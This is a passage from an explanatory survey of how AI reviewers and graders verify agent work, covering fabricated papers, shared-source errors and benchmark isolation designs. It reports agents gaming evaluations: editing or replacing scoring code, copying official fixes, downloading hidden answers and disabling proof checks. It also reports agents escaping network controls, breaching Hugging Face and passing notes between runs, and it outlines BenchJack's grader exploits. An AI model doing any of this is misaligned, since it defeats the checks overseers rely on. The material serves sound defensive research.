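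In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested the extreme case, an agent that ran no experiments and invented its results. Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the manuscripts. The researchers set the acceptance threshold so that these reviewers would accept about 32% of real submissions, roughly the acceptance rate at ICLR 2025. Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed, depending on how the agent had presented its results. A slightly lower threshold raised the maximum to 82%. No conference accepted these papers, and the models are now old.

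The reviewers sometimes noticed problems, but o3 still gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers in which it raised an integrity concern. Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabricated content in a test set that was half real and half fabricated. The share of papers with an integrity warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. With this prompt, o3 distinguished real papers from fabricated ones with 67% accuracy, and the other two models did no better than guessing. As with the web-browsing judges that were warned about the agent's reasoning, telling a reviewer to be suspicious did not give it anything to check. If the reviewers had asked for code and logs, the agent would at least have had to fabricate those too.

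*FARS* (2026), which presents a system that produces research papers automatically, similarly describes current AI reviewers as unsuited to detecting nonexistent citations or methods that differ from the code. Its evaluation therefore combined reviews by recruited human experts with an audit of each paper's source material.

### What AI reviewers found in the code

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied AI reviewers that did have access to code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, in the versions their authors had posted before review. The models worked as agents with a terminal and access to the text, supplementary files, figures and any submitted code, which 74% of the papers had. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from the AI reviews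 and the journals' own human reviews.

The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Only 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer, but the AI reviewers gained their advantage by raising more important points. About a quarter of their criticisms did not appear in any human review.

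Of 132 comments in which the scientists praised something specific about the AI reviews, 28 were about inspecting source code. By reading the code, the AI reviewers had found programming errors, leaks of test data into training, and methods that differed from their descriptions. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 noticed that the main text and the written algorithm gave different versions of the central formula. The code supported more than one version, so readers could not tell which one the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism reported not inspecting code regularly, because it takes too long.

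This is good evidence that human reviewers miss faults in code and that current models can find some of them. It doesn't measure how much having the code improved the reviews, because the main comparison includes no AI reviewers without the code.

The scientists also left 260 comments on weaknesses, which the researchers grouped into 16 types. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the reviewer treated normal practice in a field as a flaw. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce the analysis, but the collaboration keeps that material internal and nobody in the field expects it in a paper. Another 46 comments said the reviewer's demands were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. More access would not have corrected these judgements, because the files did not contain the knowledge the reviewer lacked.

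### When access does not lead to a check

Another 37 comments concerned reviewers that reported something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the full text of a study of air pollution in China but criticised it for failing to correct a known bias in climate models. The paper has a calibration procedure for that bias, with an equation and several lines of explanation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to details lost when the text and files exceed what the model can hold at once and the agent replaces them with a summary.

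Agent-as-a-Judge shows the same problem in the banking results. It could open the delivered files, yet it approved about 36% of the unmet criteria and made more errors than AutoRubric, which never opened them. A reviewer may open the wrong sheet, look at a picture of the table instead of the cell, or stop once the total looks right. In the spreadsheet example, a reviewer that opened the native file would see the same 4,830 as in the extracted text unless it displayed the formula.

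Outside reviewers often can't get the material they need. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process, most of them built on language models. The developers of 83% of the systems had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution records needed to reproduce a particular run. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. A reviewer who has only the code can run the system again and get a different result, without learning whether the published one was an honest outcome, a lucky run or the best of many attempts.

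Code can also fail to match the paper it accompanies. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a trial at the STAI-X 2026 conference, where an agent checked and ran the code for 36 papers before publication. The submitted code might, for example, implement a comparison method differently from the code that produced the published results. The organisers therefore asked authors to fill in a checklist for each experimental table and figure, and people decided which of the agent's objections to pursue. For every result, the agent recorded separately whether the code ran, what problems it found and whether the output agreed with the paper. Separate records prevent the common mistake of assuming that code that runs without an error also reproduces the paper's numbers.

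Even a perfect reproduction leaves the reasoning unchecked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

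One of the agents tested a handful of internal signals in a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The experiments were real and the numbers correct, but they did not support the conclusion. Running the code would not have exposed this failure, since the agents supplied a script that reproduced every figure they reported. The researchers also went through the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

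AI reviewers that saw only the manuscripts gave conflicting advice. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Another reviewing agent, which received only the finished PDF, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but listed the most serious ones among lots of minor points. Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether this stricter reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper, because neither of the two papers was good enough to accept.

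## When author and reviewer rely on the same tools and data

A reviewer can open the files, run its own checks and still approve a wrong result if its tools or data have the same fault as the author agent's. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several checks go wrong. It can happen even when both author and reviewer are careful and honest.

Adding reviewers does little to prevent it. Suppose a faulty shared source hides the error in a share $c$ of all wrong submissions, so that every reviewer relying on that source approves them. Each reviewer also approves a share $q$ of the other wrong submissions, and these mistakes are unrelated. If $n$ reviewers must all approve, the share of wrong work that gets through is

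$$c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

With $c$ at 10% and $q$ at 20%, one reviewer lets through 28% of the wrong work, two let through 13.6%, and three 10.7%. Adding more reviewers never brings the figure below 10% unless one of them uses a different source.

### How a careful reviewer confirms the error

A cache is a stored copy of data that lets a system answer requests faster. It is stale if the original has changed since the system copied it. Suppose an agent proposes to publish last night's snapshot of a sales database, which company rules allow only if the snapshot has passed validation. The agent checks the status page, which lists the snapshot as valid. But the page uses a cache from 9:00, which is stale because an engineer found missing rows at 9:10 and withdrew the validation. The reviewer checks the status through a programming interface instead of relying on the agent's report or the status page,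 but the interface reads the same cache. It also returns "valid", so the reviewer approves the proposal.

When an author agent misunderstands a requirement, the tests it writes can repeat the mistake in its code. Suppose a shop offers a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but the agent takes this to mean more than 100 euros. Its code gives no discount at exactly 100, and its test expects none. The reviewer runs the suite on a clean copy, where every test passes, then compares the code with the tests and finds that they agree. To find the error, the reviewer would have to write its own test from the shop's requirement and include an order of exactly 100 euros.

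A file parser turns a file into data that other programs can use. Suppose the revenue table in an annual report has a small line above it, "in thousands", which the parser drops. The agent records revenue of 7,215 instead of 7,215,000. The reviewer goes back to the original report instead of relying on the agent's notes, but opens it with the same parser, so it also finds 7,215 and confirms the figure. An image of the page would have shown the missing line.

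*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which agents used design software to produce mounting brackets, and 18 of the designs entered the approved set. For all 18, the software's output included a field indicating that the mounting interface had not been preserved. The adapter that passed this output to the checking rules omitted the field and always reported a match. A separate audit script read the parameters itself, but it treated the distance a hole had moved as the hole's distance from the edge of the plate. It passed 17 of the 18 designs, although according to the recorded dimensions, each of those 17 had a hole that extended more than 3 mm past the edge.

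Those dimensions come from the design software's records, since nobody measured the finished geometry independently. The adapter and the script also had separate faults, so this is not a pure common-cause failure, but it does show that a sound rule can approve a bad part when it is missing data it needs. When the researchers repaired the adapter and replayed the records, the rules rejected all 18 designs.

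A reviewer that compares every line of an agent's code with the documentation can still miss an error if the documentation is wrong. Suppose the documentation for a payment service states that amounts are in cents, but the service now expects euros. For a purchase of 19.99 euros, the agent's code sends 1999. The reviewer compares the code with the latest documentation and finds no discrepancy, and the service charges the customer 1,999 euros. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to send a small trial payment and check the amount charged.

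### Changing the model or changing the source

A team that worries about shared errors can use a different model as the second reviewer or give the second reviewer a different source of facts. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of each remedy separately in an experiment on agents that propose actions in simulated data systems.

The simulation has 48 types of task, twelve each for job schedulers, data pipelines, storage systems and access management. Each task has conditions that must hold for the action to be safe. The researchers created ten versions of every task under six fault conditions, which makes 2,880 scenarios:

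- There is no fault.
- Only the agent's own source is stale.
- The agent's source and the reviewer's usual source both draw on the same stale copy.
- An update has gone through only in part.
- It is unclear whether an earlier action took effect.
- Every source is degraded.

In the five conditions with a fault, the hidden change made the action unsafe about half the time and was harmless otherwise, so a reviewer could not get the right answer just by noticing signs of a fault.

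Two small language models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-8B, proposed the actions. The researchers saved these proposals so that they could test every review arrangement on the same ones. The main comparison uses 849 unsafe proposals from 16 types of task reserved for the final test.

Each arrangement had two checks, and an action went ahead only if both approved it. Qwen3-4B always did one check, using an interface that drew on the same upstream data as the agent's source. The other check used either Qwen3-4B again or Phi-4-mini, and either the same shared data or a separately maintained copy that had a 10% chance of lagging behind. The table shows the share of unsafe proposals that each pair of checks approved.

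| Model for the other check | Same source | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B again | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced approvals of unsafe actions by 40.9 percentage points (95% interval 33.1 to 47.9). Changing the model reduced them by 11.3 points (3.8 to 21.5). Zheng and colleagues detected no interaction, meaning that each change helped about as much whether or not the other was made. Even in the right-hand column, one of the two checks still used the shared data. Both checks had to approve an action, so one rejection based on better data was enough to stop it.

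One model checking the independent copy of the data did better than two different models checking the shared copy. When Qwen3-4B alone read the independent copy, 16.5% of all test proposals ended in an unsafe action, compared with 27.8% when Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini both had to approve using the shared copy. The single check also let more tasks finish safely (45.6% against 40.6%). Taking a majority vote of three Qwen3-4B runs on the shared copy did not help, with 33.3% of proposals ending in an unsafe action, compared with 33.2% for one run.

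Changing both the model and the source gave the lowest rate of unsafe approvals. With one check on each source, replacing Qwen3-4B with Phi-4-mini on the independent copy cut unsafe actions from 14.7% to 10.1% of all test proposals. But it also cut safely completed tasks from 45.3% to 27.5%, because Phi-4-mini rejected so many safe actions.

### When an independent source helps

The averages conceal large differences between the faults. This table gives the share of unsafe proposals approved under each one.

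| Fault | Same model, same source | Other model, same source | Same model, independent source | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's source is stale | 16.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Shared stale copy | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Partial update | 82.7% | 61.5% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Unclear whether an earlier action took effect | 95.0% | 86.2% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Every source degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |

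In the sales-database example, the stale copy is shared. Two different models approved 81.7% of the unsafe actions when both relied on that copy, and 7.3% when one of them read the independent source. When only the agent's source was stale, the reviewer's usual interface still had current data, and approvals were low in every arrangement.

An independent source lost most of its value when it was also degraded. With the same model, approvals fell only from 87.4% to 80.5%. Changing both the model and the source lowered approvals to 41.4%, but some of that drop may reflect how readily Phi-4-mini rejects anything.

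The researchers repeated the experiment with rule-based programs to rule out blind spots shared by the two models. They designed the two verifier programs to make unrelated errors. Together, the programs still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, and 22.8% when one had an independent source. These figures are close to the language models' 62.9% and 22.9%, so shared data alone can produce the higher approval rate.

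Zheng and colleagues also tried giving the extra evidence to the author agent instead of a reviewer. The agent reconsidered each of 192 unsafe proposals once. 92.2% of the proposals were still unsafe after the agent looked again at data from the same upstream source, compared with 69.8% after it looked at the independent copy. Giving the author agent better information therefore did not replace a check that could block the action.

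The source effect disappeared on financial questions. The researchers used 240 questions from FinQA, a dataset about companies' financial reports, to build 960 scenarios in which the shared version of a table could be corrupted while the independent version stayed correct. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer, whichever table it saw. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the wrong answers when it had the corrupted table and 20% when it had the correct one. The model that answered the questions gave wrong answers for 43.3% of the uncorrupted tables. A correct table doesn't help a reviewer that cannot work out the answer from it, so Zheng and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where the reviewer can interpret the evidence.

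The experiment also differs from the grading of finished work. It tests whether small models running on a laptop approve a single proposed action, with faults whose type and frequency the researchers chose. It includes nothing like a test suite written by the author agent or misleading documentation. The percentages will not carry over to a capable AI model that reviews a patch or a financial model, but the mechanism probably will, since the rule-based verifiers showed it without any language model. Even a correct reading from a good source can go out of date before the action takes effect, as the study's separate live test showed.

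The simulation also recorded which sources shared an upstream copy. Outside a simulation, someone who receives several approvals usually has to find this out.

### Three approvals from one test log

In the bug-fix example, suppose the agent logged its 212 passing tests before making the late edit that broke something. Three different models then review the change. One reads the log, another reads the project's dashboard, which takes its figures from the log, and the third reads an assistant's summary of the dashboard. Their rationales differ in wording and emphasis, but all three conclude that the tests pass. The developer sees three approvals that all rest on one test run of an earlier version of the code.

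Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that nobody can reliably detect this from the reports alone. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. An epistemic Sybil is a report that looks like additional support but adds no information. In symbols, a new report $Z$ is an epistemic Sybil relative to the existing reports $R$ if

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

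where $\Theta$ is the fact in question and $I$ measures how much $Z$ reveals about it to someone who already has $R$. The definition does not depend on who wrote the report or how it is worded.

The proof needs only two reports. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, each report is right with probability $p$, and both reports support the claim. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability that the claim is true is $p$. If they are independent, it is

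$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.7$, the probability is 0.70 for copies and about 0.845 for independent reports. The text of the reports can be identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the reports must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them. Knowing how accurate each reviewer is does not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes that $p$ is known.

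The error grows with the number of copies. If each approval in the bug-fix example has a 70% chance of being right, the developer should be 70% confident that the tests pass, since the second and third approvals only repeat the log. Treating all three approvals as independent gives $0.7^3 / (0.7^3 + 0.3^3)$, or about 93%.

Comparing the wording of rationales can be an unreliable way to find copies. Bara tested a program that grouped similar rationales and treated each group as one source. Rewriting the rationales in different styles changed the average number of groups by 1.4, but increasing the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. The styles came from fixed templates designed to mislead the program, so the result shows that the method can fail badly, not how often it would fail in practice. For the developer, three differently worded rationales are therefore poor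 evidence of three separate checks.

Copying is the extreme case. Two reviewers that read the same log separately can still correct each other's misreadings, but they cannot correct the log. Bara describes this with an effective number of independent reports:

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho\,(m-1)}$$

Here $m$ is the actual number of reports and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0 and every report counts in full. If the errors are identical, $\rho$ is 1 and all the reports together count as one.

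To measure the effect, Bara had a small language model estimate the revenue of invented companies from short, somewhat inaccurate memos. With one reading of one memo, a range meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so 94% of the time. With 32 readings of the same memo, treated as independent, the range became much too narrow and contained the true figure only 26% of the time. But with 16 readings of 16 different memos, it did so 93% of the time.

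Bara's estimates imply that 32 readings of the same memo would have been equivalent to about 2.8 independent reports if they had shared only the memo's inaccuracy. They were equivalent to only about 1.2, because the model also tended to misread a memo the same way each time. These numbers are illustrative, since they come from a single-author preprint that uses one small model and one artificial task, but the proof does not depend on them.

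### Tracing approvals back to their origins

To tell copies from separate evidence, the developer needs a record of where each approval came from. A provenance graph is such a record. It links every item to the items that someone or something used to produce it, and the items at the far end, with nothing recorded behind them, are its roots. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, use these roots to define independence. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the sets of accepted roots of two items, the items are independent only if

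$$R_u \neq \emptyset, \qquad R_v \neq \emptyset, \qquad R_u \cap R_v = \emptyset$$

Each item must have at least one accepted root, and the two items must share none. Without the first requirement, a report of unknown origin would count as independent of everything.

In the bug-fix example, the summary draws on the dashboard, which draws on the log. All three approvals therefore have the log as their root, so no two are independent. Counting them separately is what He and Yu call "false corroboration." They wrote the definition for agents with long-term memory, where several stored notes may come from one web page. Their software implements only a simplified version of the check.

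The definition becomes awkward when a reviewer gathers new evidence. Suppose a fourth reviewer runs the 212 tests on the final code and finds a failure, which contradicts the log. A more complete graph would trace both the log and the new run back to the same test suite, so under a literal reading of the definition they are not independent. Even two people who inspect the same patch would not be independent, because both have to read it.

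Wang and colleagues count a shared source as a common cause only if a particular error in it can affect the quantity or criterion being judged and nothing controls that error. In one of their engineering examples, two simulation reports that use the same faulty mesh (the grid on which the software calculates) do not support each other if the fault can change the temperature both report.

Under this rule, independence depends on the claim being checked. If the claim is that all 212 tests pass, the new run is independent of the log, because an out-of-date log cannot affect it and even a badly chosen test either passes or fails. If the claim is that the bug is gone, the two runs are not independent, because both use the same suite and would miss the bug if the suite lacks a test for it. If the claim is that the program runs 18% faster, the suite may not matter, but two reviewers that time the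 program on the same overloaded machine could both get a misleading result.

This approach is weak because it requires someone to know how an error could spread. Until someone notices the line missing from the annual report, a reviewer could easily dismiss the parser as a neutral way to open a file. It is safer to treat a shared source as a common cause until someone can explain why its errors cannot reach the claim. Wang and colleagues' framework is similarly cautious in that it withholds approval when a required fact is unknown.

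Little evidence exists yet on how much such a check adds. Wang and colleagues tested their framework on 29 hazardous cases. When they switched off the common-cause check, one of the four cases in the relevant group got through, and other checks stopped the remaining three. The team wrote both the rules and the cases, so this tests whether the software follows its specification.

A provenance graph also cannot prove that two reports are independent. Bara points out that two documents may rely on a source that nobody recorded, and that an author with something to gain can lie about where a report came from. Even an honest record can be misleading if it describes only the plan. Wang and colleagues read the provenance again after the checks have run, because two tools meant to be separate may have used the same cache. In the sales-database example, a plan that listed the status page and the programming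 interface as two sources would have looked sound. The overlap would appear only in a record of where each request got its data.

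## When the agent can alter the place where it is graded

When a reviewer works in an environment that the author agent can change, the agent's actions affect what the reviewer finds. In the bug-fix example, the agent could delete a failing test. A reviewer that then runs the suite in the same folder sees only passes, even though it really ran the tests and the suite was sound before the agent edited it. A stale cache or a faulty parser also misleads a reviewer, but does so regardless of what the agent did.

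An agent can alter the place where it is graded by accident. Agents often work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Suppose the agent upgrades a library so that its new code runs, but doesn't record the upgrade in the project. All 212 tests pass in its container, but the program crashes on any machine without the upgrade. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without doing the task. A reviewer that runs the tests in the agent's container can approve bad work whether the cause is an accident or reward hacking.

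Read access can also invalidate a grade. An agent that has seen the expected outputs can write a program that only returns those outputs.

### What the agent may be able to reach

| Within the agent's reach | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Tests | An agent that can read them can handle only the tested cases. One that can edit them can remove the failures. |
| Reference answers | The agent can submit them without working anything out. |
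| Scoring code | The reported score may no longer depend on the work. |
| Installed libraries and tools | Sound tests give false results, because the programs they call behave differently. |
| Project history | The agent can copy the fix that the project's developers made later. |
| Network | The agent can look up published solutions or leave notes for later runs. |
| Permissions | Broad rights can open files that the benchmark's designers meant to protect. |

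METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, documented early cases of reward hacking in 2025. In one, a model retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already calculated. In another, a model replaced the scoring program with one that accepts every submission. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of evaluation runs. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring function. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

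The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues report that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the repository's history. Although the tests worked properly and the copied fixes were correct, the score overstated the model's ability to fix bugs.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, Wang and several colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight popular benchmarks to find out how high an agent could score by exploiting the grader alone. Buntz reports that their program, without solving any tasks, scored 100% on five of them, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks.

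The team's May paper covers ten benchmarks and reports near-perfect scores on nine, again with no task solved. Only AgentBench stayed below 90%. OSWorld was among the nine, so its lower score in April was probably due more to the limits of the attack than to the strength of the benchmark.

The attacker, BenchJack, is a coding agent with instructions for auditing. It reads a benchmark's code, maps the points where the grading program handles anything the tested agent controls, searches for flaws there, and builds an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. But BenchJack can study the grader at length beforehand. The audit therefore measures what an agent could achieve by cheating, and ordinary agents may cheat much less often.

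Wang and colleagues found 219 flaws, which they sort into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The answers are within the agent's reach.
- The grader executes code or data that the agent supplied.
- Text in the submission can manipulate a model that acts as judge.
- The scorer matches words too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The grader trusts output that the agent can influence.
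- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

Shared environments and misplaced trust in output did the most damage because one such flaw often affects every task in a benchmark. Many of the other flaws affect only one task and barely change the overall score.

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent can alter the place where it is graded even though the tests run in a fresh container. The benchmark applies the agent's patch in that container and restores its own test files before running them, but it leaves the patch's other files in place. One short configuration file in the patch is enough to make the test program report a pass for every test, and the grader accepts those reports.

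The researchers also had a coding agent repair each benchmark and let BenchJack attack it again. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but they cut the success of new attacks by more than half on only four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack found new exploits. The researchers attribute this to the basic design of such benchmarks, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process, which a small repair cannot change.

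On the four more robust benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, though a stronger attacker might find some.

### What agents do without being told to cheat

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested two protections separately. Their agents edited code for three machine-learning tasks, in workspaces that contained both the scoring code and the held-out test data. A scripted attacker tried to falsify the score and to read the test data during training. Each combination of protection and language model had 120 scripted runs, and every run gave the same result:

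| Protection | Falsifying the score | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Scoring with a clean outside copy of the code | Blocked | Succeeded |
| No access to test data during training | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Results this uniform mainly confirm that the protections work as intended. They also show that locking the scoring code is no substitute for guarding against leaked answers, or vice versa.

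The unscripted runs are more informative. Although the agents were told only to improve the score, they tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs. None opened the held-out data. Scoring with a clean copy of the code stopped the tampering from affecting the result, but made the typical run 25% to 31% longer. The two language models, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were small. The rate of attempted tampering was one half for both, and each ran with two agent designs, so the rate may depend heavily on the design.

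*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Berkeley audit, presents a larger collection of 456 agent runs, drawn from more than 31,000 public runs and examined in detail by people. Of the 456, 69% contained at least one episode of reward hacking, typically partway through a run that had begun with legitimate work. Because the collection includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited, the 69% figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

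The same study tested whether software could detect if an agent had exploited a weakness or only had the chance to. A detector that read only the transcript was right 36% of the time. The study's own system, which also used records from the surrounding infrastructure, was right 96% of the time. A transcript leaves out facts such as which files the grader received and where the final score came from, so even a careful reading of it is a weak defence against this kind of false acceptance.

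In the most serious known case, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Grades the Agent?* that the agents were searching for material related to their tasks. They were allowed to connect to a server that held copies of software packages, and they got out through vulnerabilities in it. Agents had earlier used that server's shared credentials to build a message board for passing notes between runs. A list of permitted destinations would not have prevented the break-in or the message board, because both went through a permitted service.

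### The same software without the same running copy

Dücker and colleagues recommend running a reviewer in the author agent's environment so that the reviewer has the libraries and tools needed to open the work. Houlamy and colleagues recommend keeping the two apart. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because "environment" can mean either a set of software or one running copy of it.

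A container starts from an image, a saved set of files and programs. A reviewer can start a second container from the original image and needs to copy over only the agent's work. The new container has the original spreadsheet library, without any changes the agent made.

Gandalf has several protections, but its judge still runs inside the agent's environment and uses the libraries installed there. The judge starts only after the author agent has finished. It works on a temporary copy of the workspace, under a separate user account with limited permissions, and its tools cannot modify the agent's work or the environment's data. These measures mainly ensure that the judge grades the work as the agent left it.

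Copying the workspace therefore doesn't protect the judge from an altered library outside it. In the spreadsheet with the typed-in total, suppose the agent had changed the library that reads spreadsheet files so that it reports a formula in every total cell. The judge would open the original file, check the total cell and be told it contains a formula when it holds only a typed number. Whether this could happen depends on which files the agent was allowed to change, since restricting the judge's account doesn't undo earlier changes. Gandalf's accuracy figures come from ordinary attempts at banking and assistant tasks, so they don't measure its resistance to sabotage.

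*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two stages differently. Many of its 300 tasks involve simulated services such as email and calendars. The system adds grading scripts and reference answers to the agent's container only after the agent's run has ended, so the agent cannot read them while it works.

Claw-Eval then draws on three records. The first is the logs of the services, which run outside the container and record every request they receive. If an agent claims to have sent an email, a reviewer can check the email service's log. The second is the trajectory, which the system also keeps outside the container. The third is a snapshot of the final files and the output of verification commands, which run inside the container that the agent used. Adding the tests late keeps them secret, but they may still use a library or program that the agent changed.

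Good records also need a reliable check. When Ye and colleagues gave a model the full transcript and the grading code, but not the service logs or snapshots, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the complete system had detected. When they added the logs, the model missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The complete system had found the violations by applying fixed rules to the recorded actions, such as a ban on emailing anyone the task hadn't authorised.

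Other benchmarks grade in the agent's container but look for signs of interference. Before grading, *sudo L7* (2026), which tests coding agents, stops any processes the agent left running. It takes the grade directly from the grader's output instead of from a file the agent could have edited, and flags altered system packages. The flags help when someone investigates a suspicious result, but they cover only the kinds of change the designers anticipated.

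### Moving only the work

SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues built, tests an agent's work in a fresh copy of the original environment. Each task declares the folders that should contain the work. When the agent stops, SplitBench compares these folders with their original state, records which files changed, and copies only those files into the fresh environment. The tests therefore never use libraries or system tools that the agent altered outside the declared folders.

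The same method would expose the unrecorded upgrade in the bug-fix example, because the edited code would run in a container with the old library and the tests would crash. This is correct, since the change would crash for everyone else too. If the project needs the new library, the agent has to declare it as part of the work, where a reviewer can see it.

A clean container still has to run the agent's code, which can interfere with the tests from inside. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the tests for a set of Terminal-Bench tasks into a separate container on a clean image and hardened them over several rounds. The strongest attacker that could read the checking code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

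SplitBench therefore also separates running the tests from judging the results. In one of its tasks, the agent extends a small programming language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, returns "ace". The test container receives the expression but not the expected result. It evaluates the expression with the agent's version of the language and reports the value. A trusted program outside the container, called the Oracle, compares this value with "ace" and decides whether the test passes. A false report that all tests passed has no effect, because the Oracle accepts only the right value.

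Each test, or group of related tests, gets its own fresh container. In one original Terminal-Bench task, the code under test could replace a program that a later check would run. With separate containers, nothing from the earlier check carries over to the later one.

| | Gandalf | Claw-Eval | SplitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| When grading starts | After the agent stops | After the agent stops | After the agent stops |
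| Where the checks run | The agent's environment, on a copy of the workspace | The agent's container | Fresh containers |
| What the agent's changes can affect | Files and any libraries it could write to | Files and any libraries it could write to | Files in the declared folders |
| Evidence kept elsewhere | The original workspace | Service logs and trajectory | Expected answers and verdict |

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks, with AI agents doing most of the work. On attempts by ordinary agents, SplitBench gave the same result as the original graders 98.7% of the time, so the separation barely changed normal grading. Most of the other 22 tasks need a running service or set a speed target. A claim that a program runs 18% faster, for example, would be hard to check this way.

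They then let hostile agents attack the converted tasks. The attackers could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of their completed attempts. None of the other 25% succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself, and most of them exploited weak tests in the original tasks. A 25% false-pass rate is high for a hardened system, though these attackers knew far more about the grading than an ordinary agent would.

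The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks, which shows how exposed they were. SplitBench accepted none, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers admitted a converted task only if it rejected every attack prepared for it.

### When a separate grader still accepts bad work

Zheng and colleagues describe two runs in which the grader was isolated and the agent still got full marks by cheating. In one, the agent had to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. The agent's submission included an instruction that switched off part of this checking. The grader correctly applied the submission and rebuilt the project from scratch, but this didn't help because the submission was allowed to configure the checker, so the rebuilt project no longer performed the check that the grade relied on.

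In the other run, the agent had to work out which records in a telecom dataset referred to the same entity. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests, as did one from a different agent that solved the task honestly. Nobody could distinguish the two from their final files, but a record of what each agent had downloaded would have shown which one copied the answers.

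The researchers also examined six standard isolation measures, one at a time. Putting the grader in a separate environment removed most of the exposure on four of the seven dimensions of integrity that Zheng and colleagues define. None of the six helped with graders that treat a failed check as a pass, or with criteria that don't capture what the task was meant to achieve. The release gate in *Silent Success*, which passed when no checks had run, had the first type of fault, so even perfect isolation would not have fixed it.

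### Reviewers that inherit from the author

An agent can also start its own reviewer. Many coding tools let it create a sub-agent, another instance that handles part of the job. Soldani (2026) warns in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a casually created sub-agent inherits the conversation it was supposed to audit. Soldani, the handbook's only author, checked its statements about the product against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026. Such tools change from week to week, so a team should confirm how its own version behaves.

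A reviewer that inherits the conversation starts with the author agent's reading of the task, its reasons for each choice and its claim that all 212 tests pass. Li found that a single closing message barely affected how models judged a patch, but a whole conversation contains much more and may include an early decision that a failing test is irrelevant. The reviewer can then skip that test without considering whether the decision was right. Sion and April avoided this problem by giving their verifier no access to the builder's conversation.

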